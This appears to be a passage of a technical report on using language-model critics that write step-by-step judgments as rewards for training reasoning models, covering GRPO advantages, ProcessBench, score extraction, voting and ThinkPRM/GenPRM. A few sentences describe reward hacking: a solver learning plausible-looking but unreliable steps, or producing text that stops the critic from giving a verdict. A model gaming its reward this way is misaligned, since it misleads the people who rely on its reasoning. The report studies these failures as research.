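# Language models that judge reasoning steps in writing, used as rewards in reinforcement learning

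## Why reasoning models are given rewards for single steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. Language models can learn this way when a program can check the result, as with mathematics problems that have a known answer. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) traces the long written reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to such training.

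The usual reward depends only on the final answer. Researchers have tried adding rewards for the individual steps of a solution, and more recently they have used a second language model to judge those steps in writing before scoring them.

### Outcome rewards and the GRPO advantage

In this report, the solver is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete solution sampled from the solver. It is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. An outcome reward is a single number for the whole rollout, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not.

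That number means little until something sets it against a baseline, since a right answer to an easy problem is no great achievement. The difference from the baseline, suitably scaled, is the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the solver, to help estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and compares them with each other:

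$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

R_i is the reward of rollout i, and every token in that rollout receives the same advantage A_i. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per problem and scored them with a trained reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version in which a program assigns rewards of one or zero. With these rewards, if all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

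Take a small example. A car drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. What is its average speed? One rollout runs:

1. The way out takes 120 / 60 = 2 hours.
2. The way back takes 120 / 40 = 3 hours.
3. The whole trip takes 2 + 3 = 6 hours.
4. The average speed is 240 / 6 = 40 km/h.

The third step is wrong, and the answer should be 48. Suppose the solver produced eight rollouts, including this one, and six were right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. GRPO applies −1.73 to every token in this rollout, including those in steps 1 and 2, even though those steps are correct and any good solution needs them.

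When a model receives a single reward at the end of an attempt, it is hard to determine which parts of the attempt earned it. This is called the credit assignment problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) identifies sparsity as the root cause, because the reward is zero at every token except the last.

The damage is limited because pushes from different rollouts can cancel. If all eight rollouts have the same length and open with step 1 in the same words, the six pushes of +0.58 and the two of −1.73 sum to about zero, and step 1 is unharmed. But when a sound step occurs in only one or two rollouts and those fail, nothing cancels the blame, and long solutions contain many such steps. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter solutions. Grade-school problems take around 500 tokens, while hard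 competition problems take 10,000 to more than 30,000. Difficulty makes the problem worse because, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) pointed out, most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more has failed provides little information.

Outcome rewards also mistakenly reward faulty steps when the final answer happens to be right. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematically trained annotators looked for errors in solutions with correct final answers. They found a faulty step in 3.5 percent of these solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may do better, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the sample.

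### Step rewards and the critics that supply them

A step reward is a number for one segment of the solution, and the algorithm usually attaches it to the segment's last token. A few lines of code can check a final answer, but no such program exists for a step written in ordinary prose, so a critic has to judge it. Most papers call this critic a process reward model.

The first critics were trained on human labels. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected step labels for grade-school problems and found that step and outcome supervision led to similar accuracy. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and much more data. Their PRM800K dataset holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, and a critic trained on it picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems in a test set. They used the critic only to choose among finished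 solutions and deliberately did not train the solver with it.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labels for reasoning steps with automatic ones. They labelled a step good if at least one of eight continuations sampled from it reached the right answer. They then trained a reward model on those labels and used its scores as rewards in PPO. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6 to 33.0 percent. A reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 31.3 percent, so scoring steps added a modest 1.7 points.

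Both of these critics are discriminative: they read the problem and the solution so far and output a score directly. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score for step t is

$$r_t = \sigma(f(x, s_{1:t})),$$

where x is the problem, s_{1:t} the steps up to and including t, f the critic network, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A generative critic works in two stages. It first writes a critique z_t of the step, and the score then depends on the critique as well:

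$$z_t \sim p(z \mid x, s_{1:t}), \qquad r_t = h(x, s_{1:t}, z_t).$$

Given step 3 above, a discriminative critic might return only 0.08. A generative critic would write that 2 + 3 is 5 but the step has 6, and then return its verdict. Writing this out lets the critic redo a calculation before giving its verdict, and a person can check the text. It also uses many more tokens.

A training method must also specify how step scores enter the update. *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step rewards in a group using their mean and standard deviation, then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step to the end. In the example, suppose that every rollout has four steps, both failures go wrong at step 3, and the critic gives 1 to each sound step and 0 to the last two steps of each failure. The results for each failed rollout are as follows.

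| Step | Outcome reward only | Step rewards, summed to the end | Own step's reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | −1.73 | −4.54 | +0.38 |
| 2 (sound) | −1.73 | −4.91 | +0.38 |
| 3 (wrong) | −1.73 | −5.29 | −2.65 |
| 4 (builds on the error) | −1.73 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

Even with a perfectly accurate critic, the summed version penalizes steps 1 and 2 heavily, because their totals include the penalties for later steps. Only the version in the last column avoids this. Summed step rewards can still be useful, since *DeepSeekMath* found that they beat outcome rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter solver, but they do less to isolate the error than the term "step reward" suggests.

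Step rewards have not always worked. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments with several ways of dividing solutions into steps and several sources of scores, including a language model judge, across three model sizes and two datasets. None gave a useful learning signal, and a scheme that looked plausible for linear algebra did not carry over to logical inference.

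### Three questions about a step

Part of the difficulty is that "good step" has more than one meaning. A critic's score can answer any of these questions:

- Is this step correct?
- Did it raise the solver's chance of reaching the right answer?
- What is that chance from here?

The value of a partial solution is the probability that a model continuing from it will reach a correct answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "progress" for the value after a step minus the value before it.

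The answers can easily differ. For example, a solver asked for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5 might be right 60 percent of the time. The chances below are invented for illustration.

| First step | Correct? | Change in chance | Chance from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 leaves remainder 2, so use 2^100 instead | yes | +0.30 | 0.90 |
| 7^10 = 282,475,249; keep multiplying up to 7^100 | yes | −0.45 | 0.15 |
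| 7 leaves remainder 3, so use 3^100 instead | no | +0.25 | 0.85 |
| We need the remainder of 7^100 on division by 5 | yes | 0 | 0.60 |

The multiplication in the second row is correct, but a solver that continues by hand towards an 85-digit number will almost certainly make a mistake. The step in the third row is false, because seven leaves remainder 2, not 3, but it leads directly to the right answer because 3^100 and 2^100 both leave remainder 1. Correctness depends only on the step, while the values in the other two columns also depend on the solver. With a calculator, the solver could reach the right answer from the step in the second row.

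Human labels mostly measure correctness. *AutoPRM* (2024) reports Uesato's rule, under which a step is a significant error if its reasoning is wrong or if the correct solution can't be reached without revising it. The PRM800K instructions reserved the "positive" label for correct steps that also made progress and used "neutral" for correct steps that did not. Labels made from sampled continuations measure value. As *SCAN* (2025) observes, a critic trained on them estimates how likely the model that wrote the continuations is to succeed, and that model can fail from a good step or recover from a bad one. Papers call both kinds of critic "process reward models", which makes results hard to compare.

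Researchers disagree about which quantity makes the best reward. Setlur and colleagues argue against value, the chance of success after a step, because it also depends on how good the earlier steps were. In their example, a search that ranks partial solutions by value keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and discards one that raised it by 0.20 from a weaker position. They prefer to reward progress, the change in the chance of success that a step produces. If progress is measured by the solver's own chance of success, however, the expected update is the same as with outcome rewards alone, because the standard algorithm, averaged over enough samples, already credits each step with its effect on the outcome. They therefore measure progress by the success rate of a different model. This model must be neither so strong that it succeeds from any position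 nor so weak that it always fails, since in both cases no step would change its success rate. With Gemma 2 solvers, this method raised accuracy by more than 6 percent over outcome-based training and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

The equivalence applies to the average update, but real training uses small, noisy batches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents step rewards as a way to reduce that noise. It also warns that a critic that favours plausible-looking steps can make the solver more convincing but less reliable, which is a form of reward hacking.

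The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what training is for. Setlur and colleagues want more right answers, and they note that a solver may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find one. Lightman and colleagues also value reasoning that people can follow and endorse. The false step about 3^100 earns a reward on the first view and a penalty on the second. The first view is hard to fault if only the final number matters, but it is inadequate for a proof, where the written argument is the product.

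*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) notes that standard critics often score valid but needless steps favourably. Within solutions that reach the right answer, *SCOPE-RL* (2026) applies penalties of 0.05 for correct but mechanical computation, 0.25 for needless backtracking and 0.40 for invalid reasoning. Checkers can also miss errors. In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), six solutions had every step rated correct but still ended in a wrong answer, because the checker tested the arithmetic and missed errors in how the solutions had set up the problem.

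### The ProcessBench score

Most papers on critics report results on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 cases that Zheng and colleagues built from their annotated solutions. Given a problem and a solution divided into steps, the critic must identify the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. Later errors do not count, because it is unclear whether a step that does valid arithmetic on a false number, like the fourth step in the car example, is correct.

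The score combines two accuracies: a_err, the share of flawed solutions in which the critic locates the error at exactly the right step, and a_ok, the share of error-free solutions that it accepts.

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \, a_{\text{err}} \, a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which stays close to the lower of the two. A critic trained on PRM800K found the error in 53.1 percent of the flawed GSM8K solutions and passed 95.3 percent of the sound ones, for a score of 68.2. A critic that approves everything has accuracies of 0 and 100, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. Papers usually report the mean score over the benchmark's four problem sets.

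By that measure, the critic trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 in the original tests and the Math-Shepherd critic 31.5. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model prompted to write critiques, scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9. These results encouraged work on generative critics, but they do not isolate the effect of writing. QwQ has more than four times as many parameters as either trained critic, and its score comes from a majority vote over eight critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the starting model for the PRM800K critic, scored only 19.9 when prompted to write critiques.

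A critic's score on ProcessBench also depends partly on how the benchmark defines an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a critic trained to flag the first unjustified step, and suggests, without testing this directly, that the difference in definitions explains most of the critic's shortfall on the benchmark.

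ProcessBench does not measure how useful a critic is as a training reward. It tests whether the critic can judge correctness, but not progress or value. Its ranking of critics can reverse even on the simpler task of choosing among finished solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a critic trained on sampled continuations with one trained on human labels. The critic trained on human labels scored higher on ProcessBench, 56.5 to 40.1. But when each critic picked the best of eight solutions, the one trained on sampled continuations was right 65.9 percent of the time, against 64.9 percent for the other. That difference is small, but it shows that a 16-point lead on ProcessBench gave no advantage in choosing solutions. A plain majority vote among the eight answers did better than either critic, at 66.2 percent.

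A critic used in training must also judge accurately as the solver changes in response to its scores, which no fixed set of solutions can test. Pan and colleagues point out that the solver moves steadily away from the kind of text on which the critic learned. The solutions in ProcessBench came from twelve models, none of which had trained against the critic under test.

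## Turning a written critique into a number for each step

A generative critic produces text, but the training algorithm needs numbers, so a program has to convert each critique into step scores. How the program does this affects what the solver learns.

Consider this problem. A coat costs £120. A shop takes 25 percent off, then a further 10 percent off the reduced price. A customer buys three coats and pays with £300. How much change does she get? The solver writes:

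1. The shop applies two discounts, one after the other.
2. After the first discount, a coat costs 120 × 0.75 = 90.
3. The second discount is 10 percent of 120, or 12, so a coat costs 90 − 12 = 78.
4. Three coats cost 3 × 78 = 224.
5. The change is 300 − 224 = 76.

The right answer is £57. Step 3 calculates the second discount on the original price instead of the reduced price. Step 4 makes a separate arithmetic error, since 3 × 78 is 234. Step 5 subtracts correctly but uses the wrong number from step 4. Suppose the critic writes that step 1 is correct but contributes nothing, that step 2 is correct, that step 3 should take 10 percent of 90, that 3 × 78 is 234, and that step 5 follows from step 4.

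### Reading a score from the text

The simplest method is to have the critic end its comment on each step with an agreed word, such as "correct" or "incorrect". A program finds the word and converts it to 1 or 0. The critique above gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

A program can also read how strongly the critic favoured that word. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token it could emit. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, turn these probabilities into a score:

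$$s = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}}$$

Here P_yes is the total probability, at the point where the verdict belongs, of all tokens that count as yes, and P_no is the same total for tokens that count as no. If P_yes for step 3 is 0.03 and P_no is 0.95, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.95), or about 0.03. Gulati and Wunder call a sampled yes or no a "one-bit degradation" of this score.

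Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built a critic called GenRM on the same idea. They fine-tuned a model to write a critique of a whole solution and then answer whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of the token "Yes". Since any one critique may contain mistakes, they sample K critiques and average the results:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, z^{(i)}), \qquad z^{(i)} \sim p(z \mid x, y)$$

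where x is the problem, y the solution and z^(i) the i-th critique. They used K = 32. They call the method majority voting, although it averages probabilities and counts no votes. The same formula works for a single step. If four critiques give step 3 probabilities of 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.94, its score is 0.25.

In one of the paper's examples, a solution overlooks the word "each" in a problem about the price of streaming services. A discriminative critic scored the solution 0.999, while GenRM scored it 0.0015. For a solution with an algebra mistake in a harder problem, the discriminative critic's score was 0.827 and GenRM's was 0.438. GenRM's score is an average, so 0.438 could come from 32 critiques that all gave scores near 0.438, or from 14 that gave scores near 1 and 18 that gave scores near 0. Zhang and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train a solver.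 On GSM8K, choosing with GenRM raised the share of problems solved by Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73 to 93.4 percent.

Once the critic has written its reasoning, the probability of its verdict may be a poor measure of its uncertainty. After the words "3 × 78 is 234", the verdict on step 4 is almost settled, so its probability will be close to 0 or 1. Most of the uncertainty is in which critique the model writes, and the only way to measure that is to sample repeatedly.

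A three-level score based on PRM800K's labels gives +1 to a correct step that advances the solution, 0 to a correct step that does not, and −1 to a wrong step. A designer could instead reserve the middle level for steps the critic cannot decide, but models may not use that option when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested this in fact-checking, where judges could answer that the evidence for a claim conflicts. A panel of three models still took a side on 18.7 percent of 150 claims with conflicting evidence, even though the prompt explained the option at length and gave three worked examples. When the prompt only named the available labels, four newer models, each tested alone, took a side on 59 to 64 percent of such claims.

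A score from 0 to 10 is finer, but a 6 and a 7 differ in meaning only if the prompt or the training defines the scale. GenAC, discussed in a later section, trains its critic to use such a scale for the chance of success. Token probabilities can also be used to average over the possible scores. If the critic gives step 3 a score of 2 with probability 0.5, 3 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.2, the most likely score is 2 and the weighted mean is 3.1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. With the mean, judges that wrote no reasoning beat judges that did in 30 of 40 comparisons, which is consistent with the idea that written reasoning makes the final probabilities less informative. Some models write numbers digit by digit, so the probability of the first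 token doesn't distinguish a score of 1 from a score of 10.

The critic can also read the whole solution once and list the numbers of the wrong steps, here 3 and 4. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this format and penalizes the tokens in the listed steps. A single critique covers every step, which saves computation. However, any unlisted step counts as correct, so the program can't distinguish a step the critic approved from one the critic overlooked.

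The table shows the result of each method, using invented probabilities and scores.

| Step | Verdict word | Probability of "correct" | Average over four critiques | Three-level score | 0 to 10 score | In the error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds nothing) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 7 | no |
| 2 (sound) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | +1 | 10 | no |
| 3 (wrong discount) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 | −1 | 2 | yes |
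| 4 (wrong product) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.26 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 (builds on errors) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | +1 | 6 | no |

### Voting over several critiques

Combining several critiques' lists of wrong steps requires a voting rule. Suppose four critiques of the coat solution flag steps {3, 4}, {3}, {3, 4} and {4}. Intersection voting counts a step as wrong only if every critique flags it, so it finds no errors here. Majority voting, as Xie and colleagues define it, counts a step as wrong if at least half of the critiques flag it. Steps 3 and 4 each have three votes, so majority voting finds both errors. Xie and colleagues also tested a union rule, under which one vote is enough, and an averaging rule, which would give each of these steps three quarters of the full penalty.

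The rules trade missed errors against false alarms. Assume that each critique catches a real error with probability 0.7, wrongly flags a sound step with probability 0.1, and does so independently of the others. Intersection of four then catches 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, of the errors. A rule of at least two votes misses an error only if no critique or exactly one critique catches it:

$$1 - 0.3^4 - 4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.92$$

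The same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.7 gives a false alarm rate of about 5 percent.

False alarms matter more than these rates suggest because most steps are sound. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) used a sample of PRM800K in which 11.2 percent of the steps contained errors. The last two columns below apply that share to 1,000 steps, of which 112 are wrong.

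| Rule | Errors caught | Sound steps flagged | Wrong steps flagged, of 112 | Sound steps flagged, of 888 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critique | 70% | 10% | 78 | 89 |
| At least 1 of 4 (union) | 99% | 34% | 111 | 305 |
| At least 2 of 4 (majority) | 92% | 5% | 103 | 46 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 65% | 0.4% | 73 | 3 |
| All 4 (intersection) | 24% | 0.01% | 27 | 0 |

With a single critique, more than half of the penalties would fall on sound steps.

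In practice the critiques are not independent, because they usually come from the same model with the same prompt. If the model tends to misread "the reduced price", most of its critiques will approve step 3. Suppose each critique has a 0.85 probability of catching any given error among four fifths of the errors, and a 0.1 probability for the remaining, harder fifth. The average is still 0.7, but the two-vote rule now catches 80 percent of the errors instead of 92. Under a majority rule, adding more critiques makes the harder errors even more likely to be missed. Intersection now catches 42 percent, more than before, because the critiques tend to succeed on the same errors. Voting also fails to remove false alarms that the critiques share.

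The experiments by Xie and colleagues suggest that their critiques were far from independent. If each critique independently caught 70 percent of errors, intersection voting would catch 49 percent with two critiques, 24 percent with four and 6 percent with eight. Yet when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver with intersection voting, its average accuracy on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 33.2 percent with two critiques to 34.1 percent with four and 35.0 percent with eight. A few very accurate penalties may be enough to improve the solver, but it seems more likely that the critiques largely agreed.

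The best rule also varied with the solver. With four critiques, a Llama solver of 1 billion parameters averaged 15.7 percent on mathematics benchmarks under intersection, 14.0 under union and 13.9 under majority. A Qwen solver of 7 billion parameters averaged 35.0 percent under union, 34.8 under majority and 33.7 under intersection. With a single critique and no voting, it reached 34.4 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that weak solvers need precise penalties, while stronger ones lose useful exploration if a rule is too strict. The solvers came from different model families and had different critics, so size may not be the cause.

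### Where the conversion fails

Every method above depends on how a program divides the solution into steps. Xie and colleagues split it at line breaks and wrap each piece in numbered tags. But a solver may put a line break in the middle of an argument. If it breaks step 3 before "so a coat costs", the program counts six steps, and the faulty multiplication becomes step 5. A critic that follows the argument instead of the tags may still call it step 4. The program then penalizes the subtraction 90 − 12 = 78 instead of the multiplication. A program can reject an output with the wrong number of verdicts, but if the number is right, it can't tell from a bare list that the critic matched verdicts to the wrong steps. StepWiser, a later system, replaces line breaks with learned segmentation.

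Malformed output is another common problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tries six extraction rules in order of priority and has an "Undefined" category alongside correct and incorrect. In its short setting, each judge may write only 10 tokens, and models that always reason before answering use them all before they reach a verdict. Long critiques can also be cut off. Xie and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens, and the error list comes at the end. If the list is cut off, a program that doesn't check whether it is missing would treat every step as sound. Ye and colleagues, who ask for critiques in the structured format JSON, tried several prompts and found it crucial to choose one that produced more valid output.

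A training system also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Scoring them as wrong penalizes the solver for the critic's failure, while scoring them as right rewards the solver for text that stops the critic from giving a verdict. Discarding them skews training towards solutions that are easy to judge. In an evaluation, researchers can choose the rule that works against their own conclusion, as *Cherry-pick Override* did with two unusable responses. No rule is as safe in training, because the solver adapts to it.

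Systems also differ in how they label steps after the first error. PRM800K's annotations stop at that error, so the multiplication in step 4 would receive no label. Xie and colleagues instruct the critic to judge each step independently and not to fault a step just for using an earlier wrong result. Under this instruction, step 4 is wrong and step 5 is sound. A stricter convention marks every step that depends on an error as wrong, including step 5. A solver that makes an early mistake and keeps writing then receives more penalties than one that stops, even if all its later work is valid.

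Finally, a verdict can contradict the critique. The critic might correct a step by writing that 3 × 78 is 234 and still end with "correct", and a program that reads only the last word would reward the step. The order of the output affects this risk. Ye and colleagues ask for the reasoning before the verdict, so that the reasoning can inform it. Xie and colleagues have the critic judge the whole solution first and then list the wrong steps, so it can answer "Yes" and still list errors. A simple check can catch that conflict, but only another reader can tell when a verdict contradicts the prose before it.

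### Measuring disagreement between critiques

Averaging treats a score of 0.5 as a middling step, when it may mean that the critic doesn't know. Ye and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a method they call CoT Entropy. For each step they sample ten critiques, average the verdict probabilities to get p, the probability that the step is correct, and compute the entropy:

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

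The entropy is 0 when every critique gives the same verdict with certainty and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. In the coat example, step 2 has p = 0.97 and an entropy of 0.19, while step 3 has p = 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81. A training program could reduce a step's reward as its entropy rises. Ye and colleagues propose using uncertainty to counter reward hacking but leave that to future work.

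In a test on 1,152 steps from PRM800K, with a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model as critic, a randomly chosen right verdict had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Entropy is therefore a real but weak signal of whether a verdict is right. Counting verdicts without their probabilities worked less well, so the verdict token's probabilities carry some information even after a written critique.

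In the same test, writing a critique raised the critic's F1 score for finding errors from 0.352 to 0.400. This score combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. But overall accuracy fell from 83.8 to 77.4 percent because the critic flagged more correct steps as errors. Approving every step would have been 88.9 percent accurate.

Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into two parts. One is the average uncertainty within each critique, which they associate with ambiguous labels. The other is disagreement between critiques, which they associate with gaps in the critic's knowledge. For step 3 in the example, the uncertainty within critiques is 0.19 and the disagreement is 0.63. In their experiment, disagreement predicted the critic's mistakes almost as well as the total entropy did, and they conclude that most of the mistakes the method detects come from missing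 knowledge. The split may favour that conclusion, because if written reasoning pushes each verdict towards certainty, little uncertainty can remain within a critique, whatever its source. Entropy also misses mistakes that every critique makes, because the critiques then agree.

### Spreading one verdict over many tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, avoid step verdicts altogether. They ask a judge for a single True or False on a whole response and use gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to that verdict. A gradient measures how an output changes when an input changes slightly. Inside the judge, token t of the response is a list of numbers called an embedding, e_t. The method computes

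$$b_t = \left( \nabla_{e_t} \log p(z \mid x, o, c) \right)^{\top} e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k / \tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t R$$

where z is the verdict, x the task, o the response and c the criterion that the judge applies. The quantity b_t estimates how much the token's embedding, compared with an embedding of zeros, raised the log-probability of the verdict. The second formula converts these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1, with τ controlling how concentrated they are. The third divides the reward R for the whole response according to the shares. The judge is a frozen copy of the initial solver, and the calculation needs only one backward pass through it.

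To penalize an error, the designer has to phrase the criterion as a fault and give it a negative weight. This is because R equals the criterion's weight if the verdict is True and 0 if it is False. If the criterion is "the solution is correct", the coat solution fails, R is 0, and no token is penalized. Suppose the criterion is instead "the solution contains an error", with a weight of −1, and the five steps receive shares of 0.05, 0.05, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10. The algorithm credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, which gives −1.00, −0.95, −0.90, −0.55 and −0.10 at the starts of the five steps. As with *DeepSeekMath*'s summed step rewards, the sound opening steps receive the largest penalties.

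The main experiments covered medical and scientific questions with written grading criteria. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver, Zhang and colleagues reached 44.5 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, against 39.5 for GRPO with one reward per response. Using a much larger model as judge raised the score only to 45.9. They report that sharing out the reward according to gradient size alone also beat GRPO, but the GRPO scores in that comparison are the same as those listed elsewhere for the untrained solver. The size-based versions beat the GRPO scores in the main results on two benchmarks and fell below them on the other two. Dense rewards alone therefore do not guarantee a benefit, which depends on how the method assigns the shares.

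These results provide little evidence about written criticism, because the judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. In the mathematics experiments, the method instead took gradients of the score from a discriminative model that rated whole solutions, without using a verdict token. It reached 77.6 percent on MATH500, compared with 76.0 percent for the best of three methods with trained step critics.

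### What the number leaves out

In the coat example, steps 3 and 4 receive almost the same score under every method, although the error in step 3 is a misreading of the problem and the error in step 4 is a wrong multiplication. The critique included an explanation of both errors and the correct product, but the score only makes the tokens of step 4 less likely. It does not favour 234 over any other replacement for 224, so the solver has to find the right number by sampling. The score also leaves out which later steps depend on the error, and whether the critic recalculated a step or only judged it plausible.

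A judge's verdict can also leave out information that is present in its internal activations. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on a judge's activations at the moment of its verdict, using answers labeled right or wrong. They then ranked answers from most to least suspect, using either the classifier or the verdict probability, and counted the errors among the top 5 percent. The classifier found more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. It was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when they moved it to a different dataset with different generation settings. A training reward based on such a classifier would probably need fresh labels as the solver's writing changed.

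## ThinkPRM and GenPRM: step checkers trained on written verifications

A reasoning model prompted to check a solution often gives no usable verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they hit the token limit. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave no valid verdict in more than half of its attempts. Changing a few words of the prompt could shift a model's score by three or four points.

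ThinkPRM and GenPRM, two critics from April 2025, reduce these failures through fine-tuning. For both, a larger model writes verifications of solutions, and a filter keeps those whose verdicts agree with step labels from another source. The critic then learns to imitate the remaining verifications.

### ThinkPRM: verifications that match human labels

Khalifa and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K, some of them incomplete, and prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to comment on each step and end each comment with "correct" or "incorrect". They sampled four verifications per solution. They kept a verification only if every step had a readable verdict that matched the human label and the whole text was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped once they had 1,000 verifications, averaging 1,037 tokens each.

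Those texts contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1 percent of the 712,000 in PRM800K's training set. This somewhat understates the human input, because rejecting bad verifications also required labels. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the texts. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on a single A100 GPU.

To check a solution, ThinkPRM writes up to 8,192 tokens of verification. A program then adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes a score from the probabilities of yes and no. The score covers the whole solution, or the part ThinkPRM has seen, and the verdicts on individual steps appear only in the written verification.

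On the two hardest problem sets in ProcessBench, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's scores from 72.8 to 87.3 on one and from 67.8 to 85.7 on the other. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from about 5 to about 76, partly because after fine-tuning it nearly always reached a verdict. Random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7, which is too high for a test of locating errors. The scores therefore appear to measure whether a yes-or-no verdict on each solution is right, and they are not comparable with standard ProcessBench scores.

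The main tests used ThinkPRM to choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, the solver samples N solutions and the critic scores them to pick one. In guided beam search, the critic scores partial solutions, and the search extends only the highest-scoring ones. For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained discriminative critics from the same starting models on all of PRM800K.

- In beam search on MATH problems, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the solver, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM led its discriminative counterpart by about 5 percentage points. With 16 beams it led an 8-billion-parameter discriminative critic, RLHFlow-Deepseek, by more than 7. Averaging four verifications added over 5 points more.
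- In best-of-N selection on MATH, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM matched or beat its discriminative counterpart at every N.
- Outside mathematics, which was the only subject in its fine-tuning data, it led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems.

These test sets are small. The physics set has 86 questions, and the MATH experiments used 100 problems, so a 5-point lead is a difference of five problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the verification, because ThinkPRM was trained on reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model, while the discriminative critics were trained only on labels.

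ThinkPRM can also use more tokens on a single check. Prompts such as "Let's verify again" made it recheck its verdict up to three times, and it then scored 15 points higher than the discriminative critic on 200 Omni-MATH cases. Averaging separate verifications worked about as well with the same token budget.

### GenPRM: relative progress and executable checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, used no human step labels. They sampled solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH and estimated the chance of success after each step by having a second model continue from it 32 to 128 times, with more continuations for harder problems. Many steps were wrong even though some continuations from them succeeded. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the chance of success after a step with the chance before it, a method they call Relative Progress Estimation:

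$$P_t = \frac{\hat{v}_t}{\hat{v}_{t-1}}, \qquad \text{label}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_t \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here v̂_t is the share of continuations that reach the right answer after step t, and v̂_0 is the share from the problem alone. Applied to the earlier example of the remainder of 7^100 on division by 5, where the solver starts with a 0.60 chance, the rule gives these labels:

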